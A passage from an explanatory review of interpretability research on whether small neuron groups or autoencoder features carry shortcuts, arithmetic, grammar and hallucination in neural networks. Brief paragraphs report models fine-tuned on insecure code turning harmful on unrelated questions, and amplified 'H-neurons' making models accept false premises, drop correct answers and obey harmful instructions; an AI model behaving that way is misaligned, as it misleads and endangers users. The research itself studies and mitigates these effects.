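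A simpler explanation is that patching might undo whatever fine-tuning taught, including real skill, because it restores the original model's activations and the first score favours units that differ between the fine-tuned models. The model trained on the official training questions is a useful check, because it had never seen the test questions. Patching removed 6.5 of the 16.5 points it had gained, and Zhu and colleagues attribute those 6.5 points to familiarity with the question format. The model kept the other ten points, and it had improved by 7.9 points over the original model on a separate set of problems, so patching seems to have left most of the real improvement in place. Patching also changed the contaminated and comparison models' scores by less than two points on a broad test of knowledge, though on another mathematics test the changes ranged from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise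 of 5.4.

The figure of 5,000 units is less precise than it sounds. To save computing time, the researchers measured the causal effect of 512 neighbouring units at once, so 5,000 units is only about ten blocks, and a block may score highly because of a few of its units. Even so, patching 5,000 units is a much larger intervention than removing the six neurons that favour vowel-initial words after "an".

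### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. They chose training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the data alone could not separate the shortcut, gender, from the core feature, profession.

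They used sparse autoencoders to find out what the classifier relied on. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros. Each entry in the list, here called an autoencoder feature, usually draws on many neurons, but people often find it easier to interpret than a single neuron.

Their method, SHIFT, first finds the autoencoder features that contribute most to the classifier's answers. A person then inspects each one and removes those that seem irrelevant to the task. Here SHIFT found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They did not need any biographies of female professors or male nurses to do this.

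The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The second column below gives the share of answers that were correct. The third gives the share that were the profession paired with the person's gender in the training data, with 50% being chance.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
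| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers also tried SHIFT with ordinary neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. For the comparison in the table, they instead used the balanced test data to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on gender, which was originally 37.4 points above chance. Despite this advantage, removing those neurons eliminated only 38% of that excess, while removing 55 autoencoder features eliminated 89%.

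The comparison is slightly uneven, because Marks and colleagues set the autoencoder features to zero but the neurons to their averages. As the capital-city example showed, that choice can change the result. Still, 55 neurons had a clear effect, so gender was somewhat concentrated in neurons, though much less than in the autoencoder features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports a similar contrast in another test, where it took hundreds of neurons to match the effect of removing a few autoencoder features.

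Finding such features by intervention takes a lot of compute in large models. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead fit a sparse regression to recorded activations. They report comparable accuracy with much less compute on a task that tests whether a classifier works under a distribution shift.

### Shortcuts concentrated in directions

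An autoencoder feature corresponds to a direction in a layer, which is a particular combination of the layer's units. A shortcut can occupy a single direction and still involve every unit, as the rotation in the theory section showed.

This may explain why removing ordinary units did so little for the skin-lesion classifier. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer of ResNet-50. Using only 25 labelled images per group, they chose the 1% of autoencoder features most strongly correlated with the patches, then muted those features and left the classifier unchanged. Worst-group accuracy on skin lesions rose from 33.5% to 74.9%, and average accuracy rose too.

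The effect depended on the network. In AlexNet, an older and simpler design, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy only from 38.6% to 52.8%. The exact number of muted features mattered less. Ahsan and colleagues found that accuracy rose sharply at first, then stayed nearly level until they had muted more than 70% of the features. In the last hidden layer, the features least correlated with the patch apparently held enough information about the lesion to maintain accuracy.

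Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, found a similar concentration in what language models learn from fine-tuning. Models trained to write insecure code can also start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training examples share a malicious style as well as the coding task, and a model may learn both. In the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix, one component was much larger than the next largest. This component responds to one combination of activations and adds to another.

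The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but blocked changes along that component. In a model with 32 billion weights, this removed all the harmful answers they had measured and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the coding task. Their proof that the largest component identifies the unwanted trait applies only when the trait gives a stronger and more consistent training signal than the task.

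Their method prevents the model from learning to rely more on the trait, but does not delete what the model had already learned about it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a model may need this information for legitimate purposes. The skin-lesion experiments support this concern, since removing the connections for patches also made the network worse at recognising malignant lesions without patches.

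### Whether core features are as concentrated

Most of these studies looked for a shortcut and searched less hard for the units that detect the core feature. The earlier *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) gives a more even comparison because it selected the important units first and then asked people what each one detects. It covered the five most important units for each of 232 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Crowd workers saw where each unit was active and decided whether that area was the main object, a separate object or the background. They classified 160 of the 1,160 cases as spurious.

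*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes, with five important units for each. Of the 5,000 cases, workers classified 4,370 as core, meaning the unit responded to the object, and 630 as spurious, meaning it responded to something else. In 15 classes, all five units were spurious. The workers judged only where in the image a unit responded, so they could miss a misleading property of the object itself. *Salient ImageNet* warns that the method may not reveal shortcuts such as gender or race. Since the researchers always took five units, the counts also don't show whether five were enough to recognise the class.

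In the profession classifier, the core feature was more concentrated than the shortcut by one measure. The researchers removed 55 of the circuit's 67 autoencoder features because they judged them irrelevant, and accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%. The rest of the language model was still running, so the remaining 12 features may not have been sufficient on their own.

In the contamination study, patching 1.4% of the units removed most of the inflated accuracy without much harm to other abilities, so the model's ordinary mathematical skill does not seem to depend heavily on those units. That skill could depend on an equally small set elsewhere or on units throughout the model, but the study did not measure which.

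In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) searched a type of language model that predates transformers for the smallest group of neurons that would change its predictions. They found small groups both for matching a verb to its subject, which is a legitimate rule of grammar, and for gender bias.

Neurons that contribute to a bias may also be useful for other tasks. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) distinguishes "gender neurons", which respond to words such as "nurse" and "guard", from "general neurons", which respond to the marker at the start of a text. Both kinds contribute to gender bias, but the model also needs the general neurons for common tasks.

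## Small neuron groups found by intervention in language models

Studies of shortcuts usually start from a feature the researchers suspect is spurious. Other studies have searched language models for the neurons needed for legitimate abilities, such as grammar and arithmetic, or for next-word prediction in general. If these abilities also depend on small groups of neurons, a model's reliance on a small group is weak evidence that it has learned a shortcut.

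### Neurons that make verbs agree with subjects

An English verb agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses to choose the right verb form. In a transformer, these neurons are in blocks called MLPs, which alternate with the attention layers. An MLP computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a table of weights to produce its output.

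The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural. For each sentence they measured the margin between the right verb form and the wrong one. They then estimated each neuron's importance as

attribution = (activation on this sentence − activation on its partner) × gradient,

where the gradient is the rate at which the margin changes with the activation. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "parents" and 0.5 for "parent", and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the margin, the attribution is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all neurons, so there is no need to ablate them one by one.

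Because networks are not linear, a gradient taken at one point can be misleading. Researchers often average the gradient over several points between the two sentences, but this is slow and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a number that is fixed for a given sentence. They used this simplification only to rank the neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

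For the tests, they kept the top-ranked neurons and fixed the others at their average activations. They measured sufficiency as

(margin with only the circuit − margin with every neuron ablated) ÷ (margin of the intact model − margin with every neuron ablated).

A perfect circuit scores 1, and if the circuit is necessary, the model without it should score 0 on the same formula. With about 200 neurons, the average scores over four sentence patterns were close to these values, and roughly 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 such neurons.

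These circuits were as small and as faithful to the model as circuits built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons favoured the features partly because they treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as neurons. Circuits made from those coordinates were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because a nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, whereas the output mixes the activations, so its coordinates have no special status. The choice of coordinates may also help explain why removing 55 neurons from the profession classifier had much less effect than removing 55 autoencoder features.

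Some of the sentences can distinguish the grammatical rule from a shortcut. In "The athlete that the managers like", the subject is singular but the noun nearest to the coming verb is plural. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would do well on simple sentences but fail on this one. The partner sentence changes only "athlete" to "athletes". Neurons that tracked only "managers" would have the same activation on both sentences and an attribution of zero, so the circuit for this pattern must encode the number of the subject, which is the core feature. For the same reason, the paired method could not detect nearest-noun neurons if the model also had them. Arora and colleagues also ran the search without partner sentences and again found small circuits.

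The same paper applies the method to questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could answer by linking Dallas directly to Austin, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers used attribution to find 257 neurons for this question, then chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. When they suppressed the neurons for Texas, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. This is good evidence that the model first works out the state, at least in this example.

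One neuron responds to phrases about state capitals. In most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing the strength of this neuron alone could switch the model's first choice from the capital to the state. The model therefore depended heavily on a single neuron for a legitimate step in its reasoning.

### A search that does not start from a task

Arora and colleagues decided in advance which behaviours to study. Shilov and colleagues instead looked for groups of neurons that influence the same predictions across a large collection of text, and only afterwards asked what each group does. Their search has four steps:

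1. **Attribution.** For each of about ten million texts, they multiplied every neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's first choice for the next word. They ignored the sign of the result and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. **Graph.** They linked two neurons if both ranked highly on the same texts much more often than chance would predict.
3. **Grouping.** An algorithm divided this graph into clusters of closely linked neurons. The researchers ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, removed the 17 "always on" neurons and kept groups of up to 128.
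4. **Testing.** They ablated neurons on about ten million new texts to see whether each group mattered.

The second step corrects for neurons that are influential on many texts. Suppose two neurons each rank highly on 1% of ten million texts. They would appear together on about 1,000 texts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 31. The researchers required a count at least eight standard deviations above chance, which would be about 1,250 texts here.

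The fourth step consists of three tests, each of which measures how far an ablation moves the model's next-word probabilities. A group passes on a text if

- removing the group gives a divergence of at least 0.7, so the group is necessary;
- keeping the group while removing the other neurons in the same layers gives at most 0.2, so the group is sufficient within those layers; and
- removing the group and those other neurons together gives at least 0.7, so the layers themselves matter.

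Without the last test, a group could seem sufficient just because the model hardly needed those layers for that text. The ablated group never included the always-on neurons, so all three tests left them in place.

To check the first step, Shilov and colleagues tested whether their attribution score could find neurons that other researchers had already linked to arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the relevant layer included 17 of the 28 linked to addition and 14 of the 15 linked to questions about weekdays.

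### How much of the model's behaviour the groups cover

At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new texts. In a smaller run, this figure was 9.9%, and it fell to about 3% when the researchers shuffled neurons between groups while keeping each group's size and layers the same. Some shuffled groups may have passed because they happened to contain one very influential neuron.

In the smaller run, the researchers also tried ranking neurons only by how strongly they activated. The resulting groups covered less than 3% of texts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. A prediction therefore does not necessarily depend on the neurons that activate strongly.

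A text counts toward the 10.3% even if the group accounts for only one layer's contribution. Requiring the same group to account for at least four layers lowers the figure to 8.7%, and requiring twelve lowers it to 3.3%. If groups are limited to 16 neurons instead of 128, the figure for at least one layer is 6.7%. The rest of the model keeps running in every case, so these results do not mean that a few neurons could make one prediction in ten by themselves.

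They also do not show that the other 90% of predictions depend on many neurons. Shilov and colleagues examined only the last position in each text, so they would miss neurons that act at earlier words. At each setting, the algorithm also put every neuron in just one group, although a neuron may contribute to several behaviours. The search might miss behaviours that are rare in the data.

The researchers then had a language model label 5,281 groups by comparing the original model's predictions with and without each group. The table shows each type's share of the groups and of the texts these groups covered.

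| Type of behaviour | Share of groups | Share of covered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Completing common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Making a particular word less likely | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting text or code | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing a split word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Most of the groups have narrow functions, such as completing "each other" or making the word "fraction" less likely. Grammar accounts for few groups but many texts, because a single rule can apply widely. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and copying, accounts for few groups and few texts. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be wrong or too broad.

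For many of these tasks, it is hard to say what would count as a core feature or a shortcut. "Each other" is a fixed expression, so a model can legitimately use the surface pattern of the words to complete it. The neuron group for this phrase promotes "each" only where the phrase fits, so it responds to more than the preceding word.

Other groups may be cruder. The labelling instructions include a category for groups that promote a word in unrelated contexts, sometimes where it is wrong. They also describe groups that overuse a word within a family of phrases, such as "high" in phrases about degree or scale. This second kind is closer to a shortcut, because it favours a word that is often right in such phrases even where it does not fit. The published categories do not give the share of groups that make such errors.

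Shilov and colleagues speculate that training may assign a small group of neurons to a behaviour that is frequent and requires an exact answer, such as closing a bracket, because this reduces interference from other behaviours. They did not test this idea. It would explain why small groups often perform correct and useful operations, but frequent behaviours are also the easiest for their method to find.

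### Groups with and without a critical neuron

The group that promotes vowel-initial words after "an" is one of the clearest examples from this search and is very specific to "an". The full group passed the three tests on 20,339 texts, 99.7% of which ended in "an".

To check the link in the other direction, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 texts that ended in "an", whether or not the group had passed the tests on them. On average, the model gave its first choice a probability of 0.57, and removing the six neurons changed this by 0.42. Keeping the six neurons and removing nearly all the others in their layers changed it by only 0.08. Removing the group hardly affected a minority of texts, including common expressions such as "to give you an", where the next word is "example". The model can apparently predict the next word of such familiar phrases in another way.

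In tests on 100 texts, keeping only the strongest of the six neurons gave a divergence of 0.68. Adding one particular second neuron lowered it to 0.07, almost the same as keeping all six. Yet keeping two of the other neurons without the strongest one gave about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", meaning that each neuron pushes the prediction in the same direction and several different combinations push it far enough.

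The copying group has seven neurons in four late layers and helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. In one example about malware disguised as a file called Delta.exe, the intact model continues "should check the" with "Delta", but without the group it predicts "location". Unlike the "an" group, the copying group fails without one particular neuron.

Both groups do something appropriate, so the difference reflects how redundant each group is. A behaviour that depends on a single neuron is easy to disrupt by ablation, but it is not necessarily a shortcut.

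The tests also don't show which rule the "an" group follows. English chooses between "a" and "an" by the next word's sound, not its spelling, which is why we say "an hour" but "a university". A group that promoted words spelled with an initial vowel would usually be right and could pass all three tests. One could distinguish the two rules by checking whether removing the group makes "hour" less likely after "an".

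### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Arithmetic has exact rules, so it is easier to tell whether a group of neurons computes the right thing. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

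The researchers tested this by transferring information between prompts. They took the part of the model's internal state that represents the answer to "6+8=" and inserted it into a question about months. The model usually answered "February", whatever the original question was. When they made the reverse transfer, from month questions to sums, over 60% of the model's answers were the predicted number, such as 14, or that number plus 100. It never answered with a month.

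Both transfers pointed to layer 18, so Feucht and colleagues looked there for neurons that write to the part of the state that holds the sum. For each neuron, they divided the length of its output within that part by the length of its whole output, so a neuron that writes only there has a ratio of 1. They selected the 28 neurons with a ratio above 0.4, about 0.2% of the layer. These 28 included all the neurons they found for months, weekdays and hours except one, which they ignored.

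Zeroing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and zeroing all the other neurons in layer 18 reduced accuracy only to 86%. The group is therefore necessary for most sums and nearly sufficient within its layer. It was also necessary for questions worded differently from those the researchers used to find it.

The neurons form clusters, each of which tracks the sum in a repeating cycle of length 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The cluster for 10, for example, treats 4, 14 and 24 alike. Within a cycle of length T, the model represents a sum n by the angle

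360° × n ÷ T.

For 18 + 4 = 22, the cycle of 10 gives an angle of 792°, which is two full turns plus 72°, the same direction as for the number 2. Each neuron in the cluster adds an arrow of some length, and the sum of the arrows points in approximately the right direction.

The cycle of 100 could in principle distinguish all numbers from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart. Shorter cycles make the answer more precise. In the cycle of 2, odd and even numbers point in opposite directions, and two neurons carry this signal. When the researchers removed those neurons, the model gave more probability to answers just above or below the correct one.

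A model can still make mistakes when its decisive neurons work correctly. Llama answered only 82% of month questions correctly, even with offsets of no more than a year, and most errors occurred when the count went past December. When the model got a month question wrong, transferring its internal state into a sum produced the correct total in 63% of cases (for example, 30 for "twenty months after October"). The addition had often worked, and the error came from converting the total back to a month. Someone who examined only the 28 neurons would not have predicted these failures.

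### Heuristics, algorithms and shortcuts

*Arithmetic without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025) describes arithmetic in language models less favourably, as a "bag of heuristics". According to Shilov and colleagues' summary of that work, small sets of neurons implement simple rules, for example by detecting whether one of the numbers falls within a certain range.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. On its own, a neuron that responds to even sums is a heuristic, because it only narrows down the answer. Suppose three neurons indicate that a sum is even, lies between 15 and 24, and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Only 17 and 22 fit the range and the remainder, and only 22 is even. Together the neurons determine the answer, although none of them performs addition. If combining neurons in this way gives the correct sum for every pair of numbers, they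 amount to an algorithm.

The accounts differ on whether the clues follow a general scheme or form a collection with gaps. Feucht and colleagues found that the same clusters handle sums, months, weekdays and hours, which is evidence for a general scheme. This reuse would also be hard to explain by memorised answers like those in the models trained on benchmark questions. But the scheme has gaps too. When only the 28 neurons remained in layer 18, most of the additional errors came from sums of two large numbers, possibly because the selection missed some neurons for the longer cycles. The study covers only one model, and other models or operations might rely more on separate heuristics.

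Whether a heuristic is a shortcut depends on why it works. If both numbers in a sum are between 40 and 50, the answer must be between 80 and 100. This is true however common such sums are in the training data, so a neuron that uses the range has learned part of the task. The range may leave several answers possible, but it never rules out the correct one.

A heuristic for multiplication, by contrast, could be a shortcut. If two whole numbers are each equally likely to be odd or even, their product is even 75% of the time. A neuron that always favoured even answers would therefore help on average, but it would favour wrong answers whenever both numbers were odd, which would be every time on a test made up only of odd numbers. That neuron would be a shortcut because it relies on how often odd and even numbers occur in the data. A neuron that checked whether both numbers were odd would avoid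 the problem.

Either kind of neuron could be decisive and belong to a very small group. To tell them apart, researchers can look for inputs on which the heuristic's indication is wrong, not just incomplete. The bracket-counting circuit fails this test because adding text to a nested list increases its confidence in the wrong answer.

### Whether neurons are fair units to count

All these counts rest on the assumption that a neuron is a meaningful unit. If networks spread each concept arbitrarily over many neurons and mix unrelated concepts in each one, the number of decisive neurons is a poor guide to the number of features in use. Researchers have often expected such mixing because of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a different, slightly overlapping combination of neurons.

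Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the best-known evidence for superposition was a mistake. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image network whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars, instead of mixing unrelated ones.

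Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to detect related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share.

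If this is right, a neuron that seems to have several functions may have only one, which makes neurons fairer units to count. That function can still be a poor one for the model to rely on. A neuron that detects V shapes is easy to interpret, but a classifier that used it to recognise cats would confuse them with cars.

Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis and stresses that the estimate that 90% of neurons have one main job depends on where one draws the line between one job and two. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic study from the same company. It used a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents describe individual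 neurons, and another model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also mattered most to the model.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that superposition in the neurons would cause too much interference. Linsefors does expect superposition in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, because compression is more necessary there. This would fit the result for subject–verb agreement, where circuits made from MLP activations were much smaller than those made from MLP outputs.

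Anthropic's work on the neuron basis gives more direct evidence because Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, and that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers. The second finding makes it more reasonable to count neurons from different layers as one group, as Shilov and colleagues do.

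Individual neurons may still miss some of what a model represents. A follow-up paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used them to detect harmful text. They generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One likely reason is that a trained classifier can combine weak signals from many units.

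Critics object to both the size of the claims and how researchers tested them. In the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's objection is a reminder that one can describe many neurons without understanding how they work together, but neither objection shows that neurons are bad units of analysis.

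inneratom-ai questions whether the sparsity found by Tigges and colleagues makes models simple. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in prediction error, the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 286,000 neurons per token.

The neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more specialised than they are. An expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons can appear selective because the router has already sorted the text. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet repeated this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

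The most important objection for the study of shortcuts is that a description of a neuron can be accurate on ordinary data and still name the wrong feature. On the Waterbirds training images, for example, a neuron that detects water can be mistaken for a waterbird detector. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation of a neuron should predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and suggests testing on nonsense, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt.

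## Neurons selected by sparse probes: the hallucination-neuron studies

Gradients and ablation measure how much a neuron affects a model's output. Sparse probes instead select neurons by how well their activations predict some property. In 2025, researchers used such a probe to argue that a tiny set of neurons is linked to hallucination, in which a language model gives a plausible but false answer. Two later studies retested this claim, with mixed results.

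### How an L1 penalty chooses among similar units

A sparse probe is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds up the results. To keep the number of units small, training minimises

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|),

where each w is a weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is an L1 penalty. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead.

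An L1 penalty grows by the same amount when a weight rises from 0 to 0.01 as when it rises from 1 to 1.01. A unit therefore gets a nonzero weight only if a small weight on it would reduce the prediction error by more than it increases the penalty. All other weights stay at exactly zero. An L2 penalty adds almost nothing for a weight of 0.01, so nearly every unit that helps at all gets some weight.

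Now take two units, A and B, with almost identical activations, and suppose that the best prediction needs a total weight of 2.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 cost | L2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L2 penalty is lowest for an even split, but the L1 penalty is the same in all three cases, so a tiny difference in activations decides which neurons the L1 probe uses. If B's activations are 1% larger, B alone is enough with a weight of 1.98. The L1 probe then uses only B, and A seems irrelevant, whereas an L2 probe would give A a weight of 0.99 and B a weight of 1.00. In another sample, noise might make A's activations slightly larger, and the L1 probe would select A even though the model had not changed.

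Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) describes the choice among highly correlated variables as fairly arbitrary and very sensitive to small changes in the data. *Random lasso* (2011) points out that several samples from the same source would probably give different selections, and that combining them might recover most of the important variables. Another remedy is the elastic net, which combines the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties and, according to *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), tends to select related variables as a group.

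Probes trained with L1 and L2 penalties can also rank units very differently. Suppose ten nearly identical units share a total weight of 2, and an unrelated unit has a weight of 0.5. An L2 probe gives each of the ten about 0.2, so the unrelated unit ranks first. An L1 probe may give one of the ten the full weight of 2 and drop the other nine.

### The claim that few neurons predict hallucination

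Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict false answers in six language models. (This is a different Gao from the one who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models.) They asked each model trivia questions from a collection called TriviaQA, ten times each. For training, they kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. They measured each neuron's contribution to a word as

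contribution = size of the neuron's output ÷ size of the whole layer's output,

and averaged this over the words that gave the answer. An L1 probe then had to distinguish false answers from true ones, and also from surrounding words such as "The answer is". The neurons with positive weights became the "H-neurons". They made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every 1,000 neurons, which is well under 0.1%.

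The table shows how accurately the probes detected false answers in three of the models. The figures in brackets are the accuracy of probes that used the same number of random neurons. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | TriviaQA | Web questions | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 71.5% (56.1%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
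| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 70.7% (59.7%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 63.3% (53.0%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |

Because the probes were trained only on TriviaQA, Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons capture general patterns of hallucination and not "dataset-specific artifacts". The results make a quirk of TriviaQA an unlikely explanation, but they cannot rule out a shortcut that all the question sets share. Questions that a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure subjects. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names could then predict errors in both trivia and biomedicine without helping to cause them.

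High scores on the questions about invented things are also weaker evidence than they appear. A faithful response to such a question is a refusal, which differs so much from an answer that many neurons could be used to distinguish the two. This may be why even random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected neurons did worse than guessing.

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more willing to accept a false premise (for example, by describing a cat's feathers), follow misleading text, give up a correct answer when challenged and obey harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the result is untrue. If so, the neurons would make the model more willing to answer rather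 than represent falsehood itself, and this would produce a false answer mainly when the model doesn't know the true one.

### A test across six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar probes on six kinds of question and tested each probe on all six. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion weights and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

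The average AUROC was 0.783 when training and test questions came from the same domain and 0.563 when they came from different domains. The table compares probes trained on each domain with the probe trained on trivia.

| Test domain | Form of the answer | Probe trained on this domain | Probe trained on trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Free text | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Law | One of five options | 0.796 | 0.582 |
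| Finance | One of three options | 0.811 | 0.617 |
| Science | One of four options | 0.802 | 0.604 |
| Moral judgement | One of two options | 0.846 | 0.634 |
| Flaws in code | One of two options | 0.585 | 0.510 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. But the form of the answer also changes between domains, and they count any wrong answer as a hallucination. In the finance task, for instance, the model judges whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral, so a wrong answer is a misjudgment of tone rather than an invented fact.

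The probes transferred best between law and science, with an AUROC of 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. The researchers suggest this is because both domains require structured reasoning. But law and science are also the only two domains with conventional multiple-choice questions, which could explain the result equally well.

Some probes did much worse than chance. In one model, a probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements, although that test had only 66 examples. Vaddi and Vaddi think some neurons predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another. This could happen even if no neuron tracked hallucination. Suppose a model says "yes" too often in one domain and "no" too often in another. A neuron that signals "yes" would correlate with errors in the first domain and with correct answers in the second.

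### Why the transfer results differ

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Gao and colleagues transferred probes between sets of factual questions with short answers, while Vaddi and Vaddi transferred them from trivia to classification tasks. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It used the same trivia, web and biomedical questions as the original work, and every probe did better than chance on the two sets it wasn't trained on, with an AUROC between 0.626 and 0.868.

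The original study also included larger models, with up to 70 billion weights. But size can't fully explain the different results, because both studies tested Mistral-7B. Its trivia probe was 75.5% accurate on biomedical questions in the original study, but had an AUROC of only 0.576 on law in the later one.

Labelling may also have contributed to the gap. Gao and colleagues trained on questions that a model answered correctly all ten times or incorrectly all ten times, while Vaddi and Vaddi labelled each question by a single answer. Their labels are noisier because a single answer may be a lucky guess or a slip. Even so, their trivia probe reached 0.861 on new trivia questions, so the labels were good enough to learn from. Their measure of a neuron's contribution also differed, because they did not divide it by the layer's total output. Asking the legal and scientific questions in free text,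 with the same labels and measure as the original study, would show how much of the gap comes from the subject.

### Five diagnostics for a selected set

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any claim that a sparse probe has located a behaviour in particular neurons. Two of the checks compare sets of neurons using Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of ten that share six neurons have a similarity of 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43. The results below are for Gemma 3 4B, where the probes selected between four and ten neurons for each set of questions.

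| Check | Sign of a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do selected neurons correlate above 0.7, positively or negatively, with unselected ones? | More than about 30% do | 19 of 22 do |
| Do probes fitted to resampled training data select the same neurons? | Average similarity below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Do the selected neurons also rank at the top with an L2 penalty? | Fewer than 50% do | 0% to 25% do |
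| Does changing the neurons have more effect than changing random ones in the same layers? | No significant effect beyond the random neurons | Accuracy fell by 2.4 points, against 1.4 for random neurons |
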